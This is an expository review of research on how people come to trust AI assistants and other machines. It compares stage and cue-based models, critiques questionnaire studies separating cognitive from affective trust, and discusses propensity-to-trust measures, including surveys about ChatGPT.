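People's propensity to trust machines probably matters most at the beginning. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that people rely on their general beliefs about machines when they know little about a particular system. These beliefs should matter less as people learn more about the system. The paper also describes a "perfect automation schema", which combines high expectations of machines with the all-or-none belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. Someone with this schema would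 start with high trust and lose it abruptly after an error.

### Stage theories

Other theorists think the kind of trust changes as a relationship develops. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, distinguished three components of trust between romantic partners. Predictability concerns a partner's specific behaviour, such as whether he phones when he says he will. Dependability concerns his lasting qualities, such as honesty. Faith is confidence that he will keep caring in circumstances the couple haven't yet faced. They proposed that trust tends to develop in this order, as people move from observing what a partner does to inferring his motives.

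Their survey of couples supported the distinction between the three components, but because the couples were already established, it couldn't show the order in which their trust had developed. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel later called the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary, and noted that there is still little research on how trust develops.

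In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Muir proposed that trust in machines develops in the same sequence. An operator first learns to predict what a controller does, then comes to regard it as dependable, and finally has faith that it will cope with situations the operator hasn't seen. Shoshana Zuboff had observed something similar among workers adapting to new technology, who went from trial and error to understanding and then to faith. But a later experiment by Muir and Moray found nearly the opposite order, with faith important early.

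Lee and See explain the discrepancy by treating the three components as levels of abstraction rather than as stages. People can form a view about a machine's purpose before they have seen how it performs, because machines often come with a description of what they are for, while a couple who have just met have no such description of each other. On this view, the order depends on which information a person gets first, so faith can develop first or last.

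Lewicki and Bunker proposed a different sequence for working relationships. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes its three stages. In calculus-based trust, each party weighs the benefits of continuing the relationship against those of cheating. Some relationships stop there, such as those with a dry cleaner, from whom people want only clean clothes at a fair price. In knowledge-based trust, the parties have dealt with each other often enough to predict each other's behaviour. A few relationships reach identification-based trust, where the parties share values, feel strong affection, and can act on each other's behalf.

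The evidence for these stages is mixed. In an early test, questionnaire answers fitted the three types, but the results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. In later studies, the calculus-based measure was not reliable across different kinds of relationship, so the researchers dropped it. One of those studies followed people over time and found that trust developed within relationships, which is better evidence of change than a single survey.

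The term "knowledge-based trust" is confusing because it has more than one meaning. Lewicki and Bunker use it for predictability learned from repeated contact. They hold that if a friend who promises to meet you at seven always arrives at half past seven, knowing this strengthens your trust in him, although Mayer and colleagues would call it mere prediction. In work on automation, the term is better kept for trust that comes from knowing how a system works, what it is for and where it fails, while trust that comes from repeated use is experiential. Someone who reads the manual before switching a machine on can have knowledge-based trust in this sense, but not in Lewicki and Bunker's. Lee and See also use "knowledge-based", borrowed from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, for the effortful reasoning of the analytic process.

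### Judging trustworthiness from cues

None of these models explains in much detail how people get from a system's actual qualities to their opinion of it. Schlicker and colleagues try to do this in their trustworthiness assessment model, which starts from psychological theories of how we judge strangers. We can't directly observe that a person is extraverted, so we go by cues such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. Users similarly judge a system by its answers, its interface, the accuracy figures in its manual, its explanations or the company's logo.

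For such a judgement to be accurate, the system must provide relevant cues, meaning ones that vary with how trustworthy it is, and the user must have access to them, notice them and interpret them correctly. Suppose the friendly assistant's makers have tested it on 1,000 tax questions and it got 700 right. This result is a highly relevant cue, but the bookkeeper can't use it if the company keeps it secret, and she may not notice it if it is behind a faint link at the bottom of the page. Even if she reads it, she may give more weight to three correct answers she got that morning. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people tend to be influenced more by a few experiences of their own than by large-scale tests.

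Users easily notice human likeness and often give it a lot of weight, but a developer can add it to any system, accurate or not. People can therefore misplace affective trust even when they have looked carefully, because the cue that produces it has little to do with accuracy.

In the model, a system's actual trustworthiness also depends on the user's standards. A doctor new to a diagnostic task may reasonably consider a system with 85% accuracy trustworthy because she would do worse alone, while an expert may require 95%. Schlicker and colleagues call the facts about a system that don't vary between users "system characteristics", a narrower concept than "actual trustworthiness" but closer to the everyday sense of what people can count on a system to do.

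Users get many cues about whether to trust a system from other people rather than from the system itself. A developer tests the system and reports its accuracy, a certifier reads the report and issues a label, and a manager sees the label and recommends the system to staff. Each applies their own standards and passes on only part of what they know. The developer might report overall accuracy but leave out how often the system raises false alarms. A bookkeeper who hears that an assistant is "certified" may assume that someone has checked its tax answers, when the certifier looked only at data protection.

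This helps distinguish a justified judgement from an accurate one. If every cue she can find indicates that the assistant is reliable, but it fails on a type of invoice nobody has tested, she has judged the evidence well and still reached the wrong conclusion. It would be unfair to accuse her of poor calibration, and training her to be more careful wouldn't help, because she lacks the cue she needs. This is the model's most useful addition to Lee and See because it helps identify which part of the process went wrong.

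Schlicker and colleagues also suggest how an assessment leads to trust. They represent the user's view of a system as a circle, with one part for evidence that the system is trustworthy, another for evidence that it isn't, and the rest for uncertainty. The user is willing to trust the system once the favourable part passes a threshold, which is lower for people with a higher propensity to trust. A separate threshold, which rises with the perceived risks, determines whether the user acts on that trust.

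The Air Force researchers propose that propensity stands in for missing information. If that is all it does, two people with plenty of the same evidence should end up trusting a system about equally. If propensity instead sets a threshold for evidence, they may still differ after a year of use, because one demands stronger evidence than the other. Schlicker and colleagues offer the threshold as an initial idea and leave open how people combine cues, so it is still a hypothesis.

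### Where the models lead to different predictions

Lewicki and Bunker expect trust to begin with calculation and end with affection, and McAllister similarly expected rational trust to come before affective trust. Lee and See's account implies that the order depends on the information available, and users encounter a chatbot's tone and brand before its track record. If Lee and See are right, users will often develop affective trust in a chatbot first, then collect evidence about a system they already like.

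Research on people who have never met gives this some support. Robert, Dennis and Hung tested a two-stage model on virtual teams by varying what participants learned about their teammates' characteristics and behaviour. Initial trust depended mainly on the participants' own disposition to trust and the categories in which they placed their teammates. This suggests that trust does not always have to build up from observed behaviour, although placing a teammate in a category is different from responding to a warm manner.

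The models also differ over which kind of trust survives errors. Rempel holds that people in high-trust relationships can tolerate single lapses because they reinterpret them. In one of his experiments, 82 couples discussed a difficult issue after some had recalled a time when their partner let them down. They then watched a recording of the discussion and rated the moments that had affected them. High-trust partners reacted most positively after recalling a disappointment. He adds that a single dramatic betrayal, such as infidelity, can destroy even the highest trust.

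In a two-year study of couples, Rempel and a colleague found that trust grew or declined depending on whether people attributed good motives to their partner even after bad behaviour. Whether trust in machines is protected in this way depends on how users explain a machine's errors. A user who thinks a friendly assistant is "trying its best" could excuse its mistakes as people excuse a partner's, but one who thinks of it as software would have no good motives to credit it with.

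Knowing a system's faults can also protect trust, and for a better reason than liking the system. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. If the bookkeeper knows that the curt assistant is weak on imports, a wrong import rate gives her no new reason to doubt its other answers, so she keeps trusting it where it is reliable. If she forgives the friendly assistant because she likes it, she may keep trusting it on imports too. Trust survives the error in both cases, so an experimenter would have to ask about imports and other invoices separately to tell the two kinds of trust apart.

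The models disagree more fundamentally about whether affect leads to trust or is part of it. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, mood can influence which cues people notice, and their assessment of a system can be partly affective, but trust is a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See write that trust is ultimately an affective response. On their account, a bookkeeper who calculates that an AI assistant is right 95% of the time but feels no confidence in it doesn't yet fully trust it.

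Part of this disagreement is about definitions, which no experiment can settle. But experiments can test whether feelings affect trust only by changing beliefs. If they do, a friendlier manner should not affect trust among users who give the same estimate of a system's accuracy. If feelings also affect trust directly, users of the friendlier version should trust it more even when their estimates are the same.

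Rempel now accepts a distinction between "reflective" trust, based on conscious judgement, and "impulsive" trust, based on feeling. He cites experiments on close relationships in which people often acted on impulsive trust, especially when they had little working memory to spare. If this is also true of machines, a bookkeeper could know that a friendly assistant is less accurate than another and still turn to it when she is too busy to think about its accuracy.

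## Questionnaire studies: do the two kinds of trust come apart?

If judging an assistant competent and feeling close to it are separate attitudes, people should be able to score high on one and low on the other. The bookkeeper might rate the curt assistant as reliable but cold, and the friendly one as caring but careless. To test this, researchers ask people to rate machines on lists of statements or adjectives, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to work out how many different attitudes the ratings reflect.

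### How factor analysis works

Suppose 300 people rate an AI assistant from 1 to 7 on six adjectives: reliable, competent, consistent, caring, patient and friendly. If they have only a general opinion of the assistant, those who think well of it will rate it high on all six and the rest will rate it low. All six ratings will then correlate about equally with one another, and a single underlying quantity, or factor, can account for them. If people have two separate opinions, their ratings for "reliable" will predict their ratings for "competent" much better than their ratings for "caring", and accounting for the ratings will take two factors.

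An item's loading describes how closely its ratings follow a factor, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. "Caring" might have a loading of .9 on one factor and close to 0 on the other. Researchers usually drop items that load on both. To decide how many factors to keep, they often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a factor extracted from random numbers would. These steps are part of exploratory factor analysis. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers specify beforehand which items belong to which factor and check how well that grouping fits the ratings, ideally with new respondents.

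Finding two factors means people don't treat the two sets of items as interchangeable, but the factors can still be strongly correlated, as McAllister's were at .63. People may therefore rate most assistants high on both kinds of trust or low on both.

Factors can also come from how researchers word the items. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, compared questionnaires on trust in automation and warned that similarly worded items tend to cluster, as do negatively worded ones. If a researcher begins three statements with "I feel" and three with "The system", two factors may appear because of the wording alone.

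### From one dimension to several

Razin and Feigh found 62 different questionnaires in 173 experimental studies. For about half of them, the developers had published either no quality check or only one statistic on how consistently people answered. More than a fifth of the studies used the most popular questionnaire, a 12-statement scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It gives a single score for trust in an automated system.

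Jian and colleagues based their scale on the words people associate with trust, not on a theory of it. They grouped the words into clusters using the judgements of 30 students, then wrote statements from the clusters. They kept emotionally strong words and dropped more neutral ones such as "competence" and "predictability". Most of the statements are about deception, integrity and loyalty, yet scores on the scale correlate well with scores on questionnaires about competence. Respondents may take "The system is dependable" to mean that it works properly, although the statement came from a cluster containing "fidelity" and "loyalty".

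Those clusters described trust between people. When the students judged the same words for machines, "integrity" no longer clustered with "honour", perhaps because integrity in a machine just means that it is sound. Later researchers found two factors in the scale, one made up of the positive statements and the other of the negative ones. This split may be an effect of wording, and either way it is not the distinction between rational and affective trust.

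Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, includes that distinction. Its cognitive side covers how understandable, technically competent and reliable people find a system, and its affective side covers their faith in the system and personal attachment to it. But when Madsen and Gregor analysed the answers of 75 people, the five factors they found did not match the five they had proposed. Reliability and technical competence were the weakest, with only two distinct questions each. Madsen and Gregor also reported that the affective side was stronger, but did not quantify this. A later test by other researchers found four factors, also poorly defined.

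Komiak and Benbasat (2006) applied the distinction to recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. Razin and Feigh list the 2006 questionnaire among 15 with adequate evidence of quality, though only 100 people took part in its validation. Other researchers have since used its affective items to study AI that recommends travel.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Malle and Ullman developed for robots, instead divides trust into a capability part and a moral part. The moral scale has four items about being ethical and four about being sincere. People could rate a stern judge high on "principled" and "has integrity" without feeling close to her. The moral scale is therefore nearer to the philosophers' normative account, on which trust depends on what the other party ought to do, than to affective trust.

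### A scale for AI assistants

In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) make the most thorough attempt to separate the two kinds of trust in AI assistants. They collected 56 adjectives from five earlier accounts of trust, including those of Lewis and Weigert, McAllister, and Madsen and Gregor. From these they made 33 pairs of opposites, such as "incompetent – competent" and "ignoring – caring". They expected 20 pairs to measure cognitive trust and 13 to measure affective trust.

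They recruited 200 Americans online and kept the answers of 151 who passed their quality checks. Each read two short scenarios, one about a human assistant and one about an AI. The assistants gave medical diagnoses, drove taxis, tutored students or trained people at the gym. Some scenarios described an assistant as competent or incompetent, and others described it as warm or cold. Respondents then rated the assistant on all 33 pairs and answered one question about how much they trusted it.

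The analysis supported two factors. Shang and colleagues removed six pairs that did not clearly belong to either, leaving 18 cognitive and 9 affective pairs. The same two groups appeared when they analysed only the ratings of AI assistants. But the factors correlated at .78, so they shared about 61% of their variance. This correlation is hard to dismiss because removing ambiguous items makes two factors look more distinct.

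The scenarios themselves show how much the scales overlap. The paper's regression models imply these differences, in points on a five-step scale:

| What the scenario changed | Difference in cognitive score | Difference in affective score |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent to competent | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| Cold to warm | 1.52 | 2.26 |

Each change affected the matching scale most, as expected if the scales measure different things. But a warm description also raised the cognitive score by about a point and a half, and a competent description raised the affective score by almost as much. Part of the .78 correlation therefore comes from the study design, which pools scenarios about good and bad assistants. Because the good ones score higher on both scales, the scales would correlate even if the two scores were unrelated among people who read the same scenario.

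The cognitive scale predicted general trust much better than the affective scale. With the other score held constant, each additional point on the cognitive scale was associated with 0.88 more points of general trust, compared with 0.25 for the affective scale. This may be because the question asked how far people trusted the assistant to provide "the guidance and service you needed", and competence is relevant to that. The affective scale might have done better if the question had been about telling the assistant a secret, since McAllister's two kinds of trust seem to matter differently for relying on colleagues and for confiding in them.

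People also answered the items on each scale very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was .98 for the cognitive scale and .96 for the affective one. Razin and Feigh recommend keeping it below .95 because higher values suggest that the items repeat each other. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so 18 items tend to produce a high value. A shorter scale would probably measure nearly the same thing.

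### A problem with the confirmation

Shang and colleagues report a confirmatory analysis in their next study, in which 44 people each rated two chatbots, giving 88 sets of answers. The published figures don't match that study or the final scale.

A model's degrees of freedom are the number of variances and covariances among the items minus the number of quantities estimated. With two correlated factors, that is 378 − 55 = 323 for 27 items and 561 − 67 = 494 for 33 items. The paper reports 494, so the analysis apparently included the six pairs its authors had already removed.

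The reported measures of fit also imply about 302 sets of answers, which is what the development study would have produced, since its 151 participants each rated two assistants. If the analysis did use the development study's answers, it tested the two-factor structure on the same data from which that structure was derived, which is a much weaker test than using new respondents.

The comparison model is also a problem. The paper describes it as having one factor, but a one-factor model of 33 items would have 495 degrees of freedom. The paper reports 528, which is the number for a model in which none of the items are related. Two factors fitted better than this, but so would almost any model in which the ratings had something in common. The published comparison therefore doesn't establish that two factors describe people's trust better than one.

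These may be reporting errors, and the exploratory analysis and the scenario effects still support some distinction between the two kinds of trust. But researchers who use the 27-item scale can't treat its structure as confirmed.

### When warmth raises trust

The 44 people in that study, Study A, read screenshots of two chatbots, Echo and Nova, replying to someone who felt lonely. The researchers prompted ChatGPT to write replies that would inspire affective trust for Echo and replies that would not for Nova. Echo scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale. The two scales predicted general trust about equally well, with coefficients of .49 and .55, whereas the cognitive scale had been a much stronger predictor in the development study. The sample is small, but it makes sense that warmth would matter more when someone is asking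 for comfort.

It also makes the rise in the cognitive score harder to interpret. A lonely person may reasonably judge a warm reply more competent, because comforting people is part of the AI's job in that setting. Someone who judges a tax assistant more competent because of its kind tone is more likely to be mistaken.

In Study B, Shang and colleagues divided 168 people among four conditions, in which the chatbot's replies were high or low in signs of competence and, separately, high or low in warmth. Everyone read two scripted conversations, one about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a conflict with another person. They then rated the chatbot on the 27 pairs and on the moral scale from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, and rated their general trust from 1 to 7.

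Compared with replies that showed little warmth or competence, warmth alone raised general trust by about 1.7 points, signs of competence alone raised it by 2.7, and the two together also raised it by 2.7. Warmth therefore made a large difference when the chatbot seemed incompetent but almost none when it seemed competent.

This is worrying for calibration. Shang and colleagues recommend using warmth to build trust only in systems that are already reliable and accurate, but in their experiment warmth built trust in chatbots that seemed to be neither. Their advice could still make sense for a reliable system whose users can't tell that it is reliable. But the result suggests that the friendly manner of the bookkeeper's assistant could hide the fact that it is wrong 30 times in 100.

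The interaction appeared only when the researchers compared the four conditions. When they used people's scores on the two scales instead, the effect of the affective score did not depend on the cognitive score. This may be because warm replies made the chatbot seem more competent when there was little other sign of competence, so warmth had part of its effect by raising the cognitive score.

Study B also bears on whether feelings affect trust directly or only by changing beliefs about competence. Among people with the same cognitive score, those with an affective score one point higher trusted the chatbot about 0.38 points more. This suggests a direct effect, but an imperfect measure of competence would produce the same pattern, because the affective score would pick up some of what the cognitive score missed. Using the affective scale instead of the moral one also improved the prediction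 only slightly. The cognitive and affective scales together accounted for 73.4% of the variance in general trust, compared with 72.2% for the cognitive and moral scales.

### Warmth, goodwill or feeling?

The affective scale has nine pairs, whose positive ends are empathetic, sensitive, personal, caring, altruistic, cordial, responsive, open-minded and patient. Most of these describe a manner of interacting. Shang and colleagues removed six pairs, including the two closest to the philosophers' idea of goodwill, "malicious – benevolent" and "harmful – well-intentioned". Of the positive ends that remain, "altruistic" is the closest to goodwill, and its loading of .63 is among the lowest on the affective factor. "Honest" and "fair" fell on the cognitive factor, with "competent" and "reliable".

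The scale also doesn't measure feelings in the psychologists' sense. A respondent who calls a chatbot empathetic is describing the chatbot, and may not like it or feel any safer using it. The researchers also dropped the pair that measured most directly whether people liked the assistant, "unpleasant – likable". Legood and colleagues' criticism of McAllister's scale applies here too. The nine pairs seem to measure whether an assistant comes across as warm, which can cause affective trust but isn't the trust itself.

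When Shang and colleagues analysed their own pairs together with the moral scale in Study B, they found three factors:

- Warmth kept most of its adjectives and gained "sincere" from the moral scale.
- Competence kept only seven adjectives, including "knowledgeable", "effective" and "reliable".
- The third factor combined "ethical", "principled" and "has integrity" with "rational", "consistent", "predictable" and "careful", which had belonged to the cognitive scale.

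The researchers take this as evidence that their affective scale differs from the moral one, and the separation of "empathetic" from "ethical" supports this. But their cognitive scale split in two. People may regard a chatbot that behaves consistently as principled, or they may not know what it would mean for a chatbot to have principles and so judge whether it seems orderly instead. In either case, "cognitive" covers at least two opinions that respondents sometimes distinguish.

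### Similar results from people who use chatbots

People's answers about scripted scenarios might be more or less alike than their answers about an assistant they know. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, used McAllister's distinction to write four affective and four cognitive statements about the systems behind chatbots in general. They gave the statements to 1,000 Americans and analysed how the answers grouped among the 521 who had used such a system.

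The two factors correlated at .77, almost exactly as in Shang and colleagues' development study, but this time the evidence for having two factors was mixed. Two indices supported a single factor, while a measure of how badly each model fitted supported two. De Duro and colleagues acknowledge that the data did not settle the number of factors, and they chose two partly because the theory has two. After dropping two statements that loaded on both factors, they tested the remaining six on separate respondents, which is better practice than testing on the same answers. The fit was very good, though that doesn't by itself rule out a single factor.

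De Duro and colleagues call the affective factor "closeness" and the cognitive one "reliance", but "reliance" here is an attitude, since nobody observed what the respondents did. In the first analysis, the statement with the highest loading on reliance was "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". It stayed in the final scale, although someone who always keeps the last word is relying less on the system. They suggest that people may have responded only to its opening words. Respondents may also have meant all of it and seen no conflict between trusting a chatbot's results and checking them, in which case a high score would combine trust with caution.

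Razin and Feigh report a correlation of .66 between affective trust and trust in a system's capability, but it comes from only two studies, and the printed confidence interval of .27 to .59 excludes the estimate. The figures near .78 are a better guide for AI assistants. They are higher than McAllister's .63 for colleagues, though differences in the items and designs could explain that. People may also separate the two kinds of trust less for machines, because they often know a colleague outside the task and can like him while doubting his work.

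### Where benevolence and integrity belong

Researchers can't easily compare the size of the correlation across scales, because they disagree about which items measure affective trust and which measure cognitive trust. According to Shang and colleagues, Kyung and Kwon counted benevolence and integrity as affective trust in a study of AI for preventive health care, while Shi, Gong and Gursoy counted both as cognitive in a study of travel recommendations and took their affective items from Komiak and Benbasat.

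*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI with more than one question. All but two measured something cognitive, such as competence or reliability, and about half measured something affective. Aquilino and colleagues usually class benevolence, integrity, honesty and fairness as affective because these qualities help to build a good relationship, but they accept that people can also judge benevolence and integrity rationally. One row of their table lists integrity and benevolence as cognitive and accuracy as affective, which is probably a slip.

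Razin and Feigh use three categories where most researchers use two. They place integrity, honesty and fairness under structural trust, the belief that a system will follow the norms and laws its user expects. They define affective trust as the belief that the system will support the user's goals. They treat friendliness and likability as an emotional response that comes before trust and influences it. Under their scheme, most of Shang and colleagues' affective scale doesn't measure trust.

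| | Benevolence | Integrity, honesty, fairness | Warm or friendly manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Expected to be affective, then dropped | Honesty and fairness cognitive | Affective |
| Aquilino and colleagues | Affective | Affective | Affective |
| Razin and Feigh | Affective, as support for the user's goals | Structural | A cause of trust |
| Kyung and Kwon | Affective | Integrity affective | Not specified |
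| Shi, Gong and Gursoy | Cognitive | Integrity cognitive | Not specified |

The disagreement changes what studies appear to have found. One study in Aquilino and colleagues' review measured trust in voice assistants only by honesty and truthfulness, so the review treats it as a study of affective trust. Honesty is cognitive according to Shang and colleagues' loadings, so the same answers would be evidence about cognitive trust.

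Part of the confusion comes from mixing up what a belief is about with what it is based on. Someone can believe a person is benevolent because of a long record of kind acts or because of a pleasant voice, so sorting qualities into cognitive and affective lists can't settle which kind of trust the belief reflects. With AI, it is also unclear what respondents mean when they call software benevolent. Aquilino and colleagues advise caution with the word, as do Razin and Feigh. A researcher who wants to know whether people think the company means well could ask about the company.

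### What people's ratings can establish

Competence ratings have the same problem. Suppose two bookkeepers both give the friendly assistant 6 out of 7 for "reliable". One has checked 40 of its answers, while the other has checked none but enjoys talking to it. They score the same on a cognitive scale, but only the first has rational trust. Factor analysis can't distinguish them because it uses only how ratings vary together, not how each person arrived at them. In Shang and colleagues' scenarios, for example, describing an assistant as warm was enough to raise its competence score.

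Questionnaires can show that people distinguish between "caring" and "competent" when they describe AI assistants. Changing the description of an assistant's manner affects ratings of how caring it is more than ratings of how competent it is. This is good evidence that people form separate impressions of warmth and competence, although the two usually go together. It is weaker evidence for two kinds of trust, because a person may notice that an assistant is warm without trusting it more as a result.

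Asking people why they gave a rating could help show what their trust is based on, but they may not know. The second bookkeeper might sincerely say that the assistant has always been accurate. A better test is to give people new evidence about the assistant's accuracy and see whose rating changes. If both bookkeepers learn that the assistant got 12 of its last 40 answers wrong, the one who trusted it because of its record should lower her rating. If the other keeps hers at 6, her trust probably never depended on accuracy. A single questionnaire can't test this because it requires at least two measurements and some control over what people learn between them.

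## Studies of individual differences: propensity and disposition

Some people may trust an AI system because they trust most machines. A bookkeeper who rates a friendly assistant 6 out of 7 for reliability without checking its answers might have given a curt one the same rating. Psychologists study this possibility by measuring people's general tendency to trust and comparing it with what they think of a particular system. If the tendency matters a lot, two people can see the same answers from an assistant and trust it to different degrees.

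### Measuring a tendency to trust

The psychologist Julian Rotter began this work with trust between people. He argued that we generalise from many past dealings to an expectation about whether we can rely on what others say and promise, and that this expectation becomes a lasting trait. Lee and See report that his Interpersonal Trust Scale has an internal consistency of .76, and that people's scores correlated at .56 with their scores when they retook the test seven months later. These scores are stable enough to call trust a tendency, though some people's clearly changed.

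According to the studies that Lee and See review, people who score high on scales of propensity to trust are no more gullible than low scorers, scores are unrelated to intelligence, and other people regard high scorers as more trustworthy. In one study, high scorers were also better at predicting whether others would prove trustworthy.

Researchers have since produced many rival scales. *Qualitative Meta-analysis of Propensity to trust measurement*, a review of work from 1966 to 2018, identified 26 measures in 179 studies. Participants in two studies of "propensity" may therefore have answered quite different questions.

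### One trait or two?

In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) examined whether trusting machines is the same trait as trusting people. They collected 609 statements from 52 existing scales and discarded many that measured something else, such as enjoyment of a system. They ended up with 47 statements, each with one version about humans and one about automated technological systems.

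The statements covered four facets of propensity. Three are general beliefs about the competence, benevolence and integrity of people or machines. The fourth, which the researchers call trusting stance, is a willingness to accept uncertainty, trust by default and feel good about doing so.

Scholz and colleagues surveyed a British online panel in three waves in the summer of 2021. After they removed people who rushed or failed attention checks, 669 participants remained, with an average age of 51. The four facets of trust in machines had a median correlation of .78 with one another. The best-fitting model combined the four facets with a general factor common to all the statements, which accounted for 66% of the variation that the statements shared. The researchers therefore recommend a single score, from a scale of 14 statements or a short version of six. A single score is convenient, but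 it can't distinguish rational from affective trust.

Propensity to trust machines correlated at .45 with propensity to trust people, so the two share about 20% of their variance. They are related but separate traits, and someone who readily trusts people may still be wary of software.

Their links with personality also differed. Scholz and colleagues measured six broad traits with a standard questionnaire and added a measure of the "Dark Factor", a tendency to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense.

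| Characteristic | Propensity to trust people | Propensity to trust machines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, extraversion | Higher | Higher, but a weaker link |
| Dark Factor | Lower | Lower, but a weaker link |
| Conscientiousness | Higher | Higher |
| Honesty and humility | Higher | No link |
| Emotionality (fear, anxiety, attachment) | Linked | No link |
| Interest in technology | No link | Higher |

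The result for emotionality surprised the researchers, who had expected anxious people to trust both people and machines less. Their explanation is that emotionality is largely about attachment to others, which may not matter much with technology.

Participants later said that about 35% of the statements about benevolence and integrity could not properly be answered for technology, but their answers to these statements followed the same pattern as their answers to the others. Scholz and colleagues think people attribute such qualities to machines automatically and object only when they stop to reflect. People who couldn't make sense of a statement may also have fallen back on their general opinion of machines, which would produce the same pattern.

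### Culture and age

Much of the evidence on culture is about trust in people. Lee and See describe a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans were more trusting of people in general and gave more weight to reputation, while the Japanese placed more value on dealing with people they knew personally. One explanation is that stable, committed relationships leave less uncertainty in Japanese business dealings, so people have less need to trust strangers. But the survey doesn't establish that Japanese users will be warier of an AI assistant, because trust in people and trust in machines overlap so little in the British data.

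In a comparison of online shoppers, customers in Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted a website with a simple design. When the design was complex, the Finns were the most wary and the Icelanders the most trusting. Testing only the simple site would have missed this difference. National surveys of trust in AI can miss such differences too, because they usually ask about the technology in general.

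Occupations can also have cultures. Victor Riley found that pilots, who use automation routinely, trusted and relied on it more than students did, though not always to their benefit. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reports that a third of the pilots in one of Riley's experiments kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

Age is hard to separate from this kind of familiarity. Most earlier research had used specialised settings such as flight management, so Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, studied trust in several areas of consumer technology among young adults, military personnel and older adults. Covering several areas helps avoid mistaking one group's dislike of a particular device for a general distrust of machines. But the young and old people in any such comparison also grew up with different technology.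 A 70-year-old may trust a system less than a 20-year-old because of her age, or because the automation she used at 20 often broke down. Researchers would have to follow the same people for decades to tell these explanations apart.

### What propensity predicts

Scholz and colleagues showed participants two videos, each under a minute long, of two different robots introducing themselves and moving around. People with a higher propensity to trust machines rated both robots as more trustworthy and were more willing to use them. Propensity to trust people predicted these ratings less well. Adding propensity to trust machines to propensity to trust people explained 1% to 17% more of the variance, depending on the outcome.

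The researchers also had participants imagine a game in which they could send some of £10 to a partner. The partner would receive three times the amount and could return some of it. In one version the partner was a stranger, and in the other an unfamiliar robot. Both propensity scores predicted how much people would send, but the machine score was no better than the other at predicting how much they would send to the robot. Scholz and colleagues suspect the imaginary game wasn't realistic enough. They acknowledge that little evidence links self-reported propensity to trust machines with behaviour.

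Both tests involved robots that people had only just encountered, so they had little experience to outweigh their propensity to trust. In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, by contrast, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) had 255 students work with an automated aid to search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. The students answered the same six questions about trust at different times. Their answers reflected dispositional trust at one point and, at another, what Merritt and Ilgen call history-based trust, which comes from using the aid. The two kinds of trust related differently to other measures, so researchers can't treat them as the same attitude just because the questions are identical.

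The students also perceived the aid differently when its actual characteristics were the same. These perceptions explained 52% of the variance in trust beyond what those characteristics explained. Because the experimenters determined how good the aid was, they could distinguish differences between machines from differences between users. Surveys about a commercial chatbot can't separate the two, since respondents have asked it different questions and received different answers.

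### Propensity and trust in ChatGPT

In *Propensity Matters*, Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) surveyed 105 people about ChatGPT, nearly all of them students at a Swiss university. In *Trust in AI Revisited*, Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026) asked 97 employees of a large Swiss bank the same questions. Both studies measured propensity to trust, trust in ChatGPT, intention to use it, and perceptions of its performance, process and purpose, which are the three kinds of information in Lee and See's model.

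The researchers used path analysis, which estimates several relationships at once. A coefficient of .55 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on one measure tend to score .55 standard deviations higher on the other, with any other predictors in that part of the model held constant.

| Path | Students | Bank employees |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to perceived performance | .550 | .558 |
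| Propensity to perceived process | .375 | .332 |
| Propensity to perceived purpose | .253 | .349 |
| Perceived performance to trust | .377 | .224 (not significant) |
| Perceived process to trust | .132 (not significant) | .011 (not significant) |
| Perceived purpose to trust | .206 | .298 |
| Propensity directly to trust | .258 | .340 |
| Trust to intention to use | .328 | .397 |

In both groups, people with a higher propensity to trust had more favorable views of how ChatGPT performs, how it works and what its developers intend. Propensity was linked to trust both directly and through these perceptions. Multiplying the coefficients along each indirect path and adding the results to the direct coefficient gives a total of about .57 for both groups. Less of this total came through perceived performance among the bank employees than among the students.

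Surprisingly, perceived performance did not significantly predict trust among the bank employees. The researchers suggest that these employees were at an early stage of forming trust, because the bank restricted ChatGPT at work and had its own AI tools. This is plausible, but the bank study is poor evidence that performance doesn't matter to employees, and the evidence that they differ from the students is weak. The confidence interval for the bank employees runs from −.029 to .478, which includes the students' estimate of .377. The gap between the two estimates is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

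The researchers' original model had no paths from propensity to the three perceptions, and it fitted the students' answers badly. After looking at the data, they added those paths one at a time until the fit was good. A model built this way may reflect chance features of one sample, so it is reassuring that all three paths were significant again in the bank data. But the model as a whole fitted the bank data less well, missing all three thresholds the researchers had used for the students.

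Neither study can show that propensity causes people to think well of ChatGPT. Someone who has had a year of good answers from ChatGPT may have come to trust machines in general as a result. Scholz and colleagues think propensity to trust machines comes partly from people's experience with technology.

Another weakness is that each respondent rated propensity, perceptions, trust and intention in one sitting, on the same five-point agreement scale. People who tend to agree with statements, or who are in a good mood that day, will score higher on most of these measures, and that alone will make the measures correlate. Scholz and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring personality, propensity and reactions to the robots in separate waves, and by wording some statements negatively.

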